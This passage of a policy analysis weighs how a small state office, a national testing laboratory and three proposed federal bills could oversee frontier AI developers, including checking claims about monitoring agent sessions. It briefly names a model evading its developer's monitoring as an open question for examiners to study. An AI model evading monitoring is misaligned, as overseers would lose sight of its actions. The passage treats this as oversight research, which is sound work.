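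Gyges's strongest point is about authority. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor for asking awkward questions. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check, since a month later its reviewers publicly called a central part of Anthropic's report inadequate. A state could give its examiners the authority METR lacks by granting them a legal right of entry and making it a violation to obstruct them.

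The same objection applies to a state office with eleven people and no right of entry. Such an office is still useful if it is honest about its limits. Each public report could list which of a developer's claims the staff had only read, which they had questioned, and which they had checked against records, so legislators would know if the staff had checked none.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside groups should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. An office could partly follow this advice by using some of its examination time to study open questions, such as how a model might evade its developer's monitoring. It could also make claims easier to check. An examiner would struggle to verify "We monitor our internal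 agents closely," but she can test "our monitor covered 94% of agent sessions in September" against the logs.

### Testing at the national level

Testing is the work states have least reason to do themselves. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't vary by state, so three state laboratories would mostly repeat each other's tests. A federal laboratory can also use classified information about weapons. The testing office costs $21 million more than the examining office, and New York would get more for that money by joining with other states or using federal results.

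Whether federal results will exist depends partly on Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They would need very different numbers of people:

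- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to enforce than the others.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. At 480 hours each, testing 30 models a year would take about 13 people, including managers and lawyers. With fewer, finished models would wait in a queue, and developers would press for quick approvals.
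- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Six at each of ten developers would mean 84 people with the same allowance for managers and lawyers. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Placing evaluators inside companies comes closest to fixing the weakness Gyges sees in METR's arrangement, because the evaluators would work for the government. It is also the plan most likely to run short of qualified people.

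A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have preempted a lot of state law. For that reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that it was better than no bill at all. He finds some of its provisions tougher than those of the FRONTIER Act and others softer. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

Even if a federal laboratory tests every model, someone still has to check whether developers follow their frameworks and report their incidents. A state examiner can do this without repeating the laboratory's tests, but she needs to know which version of the model the laboratory tested and whether the developer has changed its safeguards since then.
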